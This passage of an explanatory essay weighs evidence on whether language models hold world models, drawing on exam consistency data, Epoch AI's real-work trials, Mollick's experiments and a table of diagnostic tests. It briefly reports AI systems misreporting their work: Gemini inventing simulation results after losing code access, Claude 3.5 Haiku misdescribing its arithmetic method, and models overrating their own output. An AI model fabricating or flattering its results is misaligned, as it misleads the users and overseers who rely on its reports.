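Mitchell attributes the unevenness to differences in how people and language models learn. People have bodies, explore the world out of curiosity and care about the consequences of what they do. She concludes that if AI systems have world models, "those internal models are not like ours".

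That claim is much narrower than the claim that AI understands nothing, and it is better supported. It fits well with the finding that people and models tend to struggle with different subjects. But a model of the world can be unlike ours and still be accurate and integrated. Such errors also don't show that the system's world model differs from ours, because a system with a good model could still misread the question.

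*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to inferring from a few failures that an AI lacks an ability altogether. Abilities come in degrees and vary between people too, so it is wrong to count an AI's failures and dismiss its successes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Some people take fluent, wide-ranging answers as proof that language models "think like humans", while others take the training method as proof that the models "do not understand anything".

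Others think the gaps in AI's abilities have changed. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" but about taste and judgment. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works, and Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

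### Easy questions asked many times

Kelly and colleagues showed two weeks later that models still make simple errors. Their exam has 136 original questions, each with three variants that change names, details or layout, for a total of 544. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and gave the models no tools.

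The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored if its errors had been spread at random.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors were random |
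|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models scored much higher than the figures in the last column because they tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. These scores count refusals as failures. If refusals were excluded, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

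Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure, the model had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. The pattern would also fit a model that uses a patchwork of rules covering three versions of a problem but not the fourth.

However, different models often failed on the same version of a question. In one group of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, while the other three caused few errors. Models from different companies might share a gap if they learned from similar data, but something in the question might also have been hard for all of them to make out.

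Weak vision is a large part of the problem. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, also found that misreading the picture was the most common kind of error.

Extra reasoning improved Gemini 4 Carbon's answers about images only slightly. When the researchers reduced its reasoning effort from high to low, its score for consistently right answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Thinking longer may not recover a detail the model missed in the image. Even an AI with an accurate model of the world could give a wrong answer after misreading an image.

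About 8% of the wrong answers look more like what a patchwork would produce. In these, a model either answered the well-known version of a riddle even though the researchers had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. Other mistakes were slips in carrying out simple text tasks, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of these 132 slips, the response reached the right answer step by step and then gave a different one.

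The exam doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. They also removed original questions that fewer than three out of four people had solved, yet people got only 90.8% of the remaining originals right. Nobody tested whether people would get all four versions of a question right four times each.

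### Good facts and poor judgment

Real work can expose weaknesses that exam questions miss. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

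Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November, there were still no tasks on which any of six newer models met Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also ranked their own work above better work by people.

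A new employee who knew the subject well could have all these faults, so they don't show that an AI lacks a world model. Hong, Burnham and Bye offer other reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance in useful work. Benchmarks often contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. Training that rewards easily graded answers might improve a model's knowledge without doing much for its judgment.

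### Signs an observer could look for

One kind of error can have several causes, so an observer has to compare a system's responses to different tests. The table shows what to expect from a system that relies mainly on an integrated world model, on a patchwork of rules, or on outside tools.

| Test | Integrated model | Patchwork of rules | Tool-dependent system | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single question | Right answer | Right answer if a rule covers it | Right answer if a tool can supply it | Evidence |
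| The same question reworded | Same answer, unless it misreads the question | Answer may change | Answer may change if it sends a different query | Partly evidence |
| A small change in the situation | The answer and related answers change correctly | May answer as if nothing had changed | Right if the tool takes account of the change | Partly evidence |
| Loss of tools | Loses recent facts and long calculations but keeps the structure of the problem | Still handles familiar problems | Fails or makes up an answer | Mostly inference |
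| A task with no verifier | As good as its model of the subject | Good on familiar tasks, poor on new ones | More mistakes reach the user | Inference |
| A request to explain its method | Plausible account, which may be false | Plausible account, which may be false | Plausible account, which may leave out the tool's part | Mostly evidence |

There is good evidence that a right answer reveals little about the system behind it. The network trained on Manhattan's shortest routes gave almost perfect directions without a coherent map, and Block's lookup table shows that even good conversation is possible in principle without a model of the world. Asking for an explanation doesn't help much. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it did arithmetic, and the models in the potemkin study could define concepts they then misapplied. Yet users often see only a single answer with an explanation.

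Experiments have shown that rewording a question can change a model's answer, but they haven't shown that a patchwork is the usual reason. Small changes in the situation are more informative. Forced detours made that same Manhattan network fail, new kinds of ring defeated KataGo after its developer's repairs, and some language models gave the familiar answers to altered riddles. The entries for an integrated model come mostly from its definition, because no large system is known to have one.

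Real systems may not fit a single column. In the experiment where Gemini lost access to code, it made up the results of a simulation, as a tool-dependent system might, but it had also set up the right equations. The row on tasks with no verifier is an inference, because weaker performance on open-ended work would be consistent with all three designs.

### A casual user, an expert and an auditor

A casual user asks a few questions, usually once each, and often can't check the answers. A model that is right 98% of the time will answer ten questions without an error in 82% of cases, so the user has little chance of seeing any difference between the designs. If a mistake does appear, the user may read too much into it, since a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be excellent at chemistry.

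Experts can judge whether an answer is good, not just whether it sounds good, and can change a problem in ways whose effects they know. Epoch's staff found a 17-point difference between two models that looked about equal on benchmarks. But experts also apply to AI the expectations they have of people. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas and planned a service to tell equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects.

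Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had produced it after a semester's work. Such a plan would also suggest that the students had some ability to run the business. It is weaker evidence of that ability in an AI, and the services the plan depended on weren't yet in place. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

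An auditor can remove a model's tools, alter one fact and see which other answers change, or run consistency checks on thousands of questions that no expert could answer. Kelly and colleagues had 3,264 answers from each model, which gave them about 73 wrong ones to study even from GPT-6.2 Astra.

An auditor may not need to be as capable as the system being audited. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but when it assessed answers for errors, GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, agreed with its verdict 95% of the time. However, the experiment used GPT-5.4's judgment as the standard of truth, and someone auditing the most capable model available would have no stronger one to consult. After finding a wrong answer, the auditor would also still have to work out whether the system misread the question, lacked a rule or had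 a faulty model of the world.
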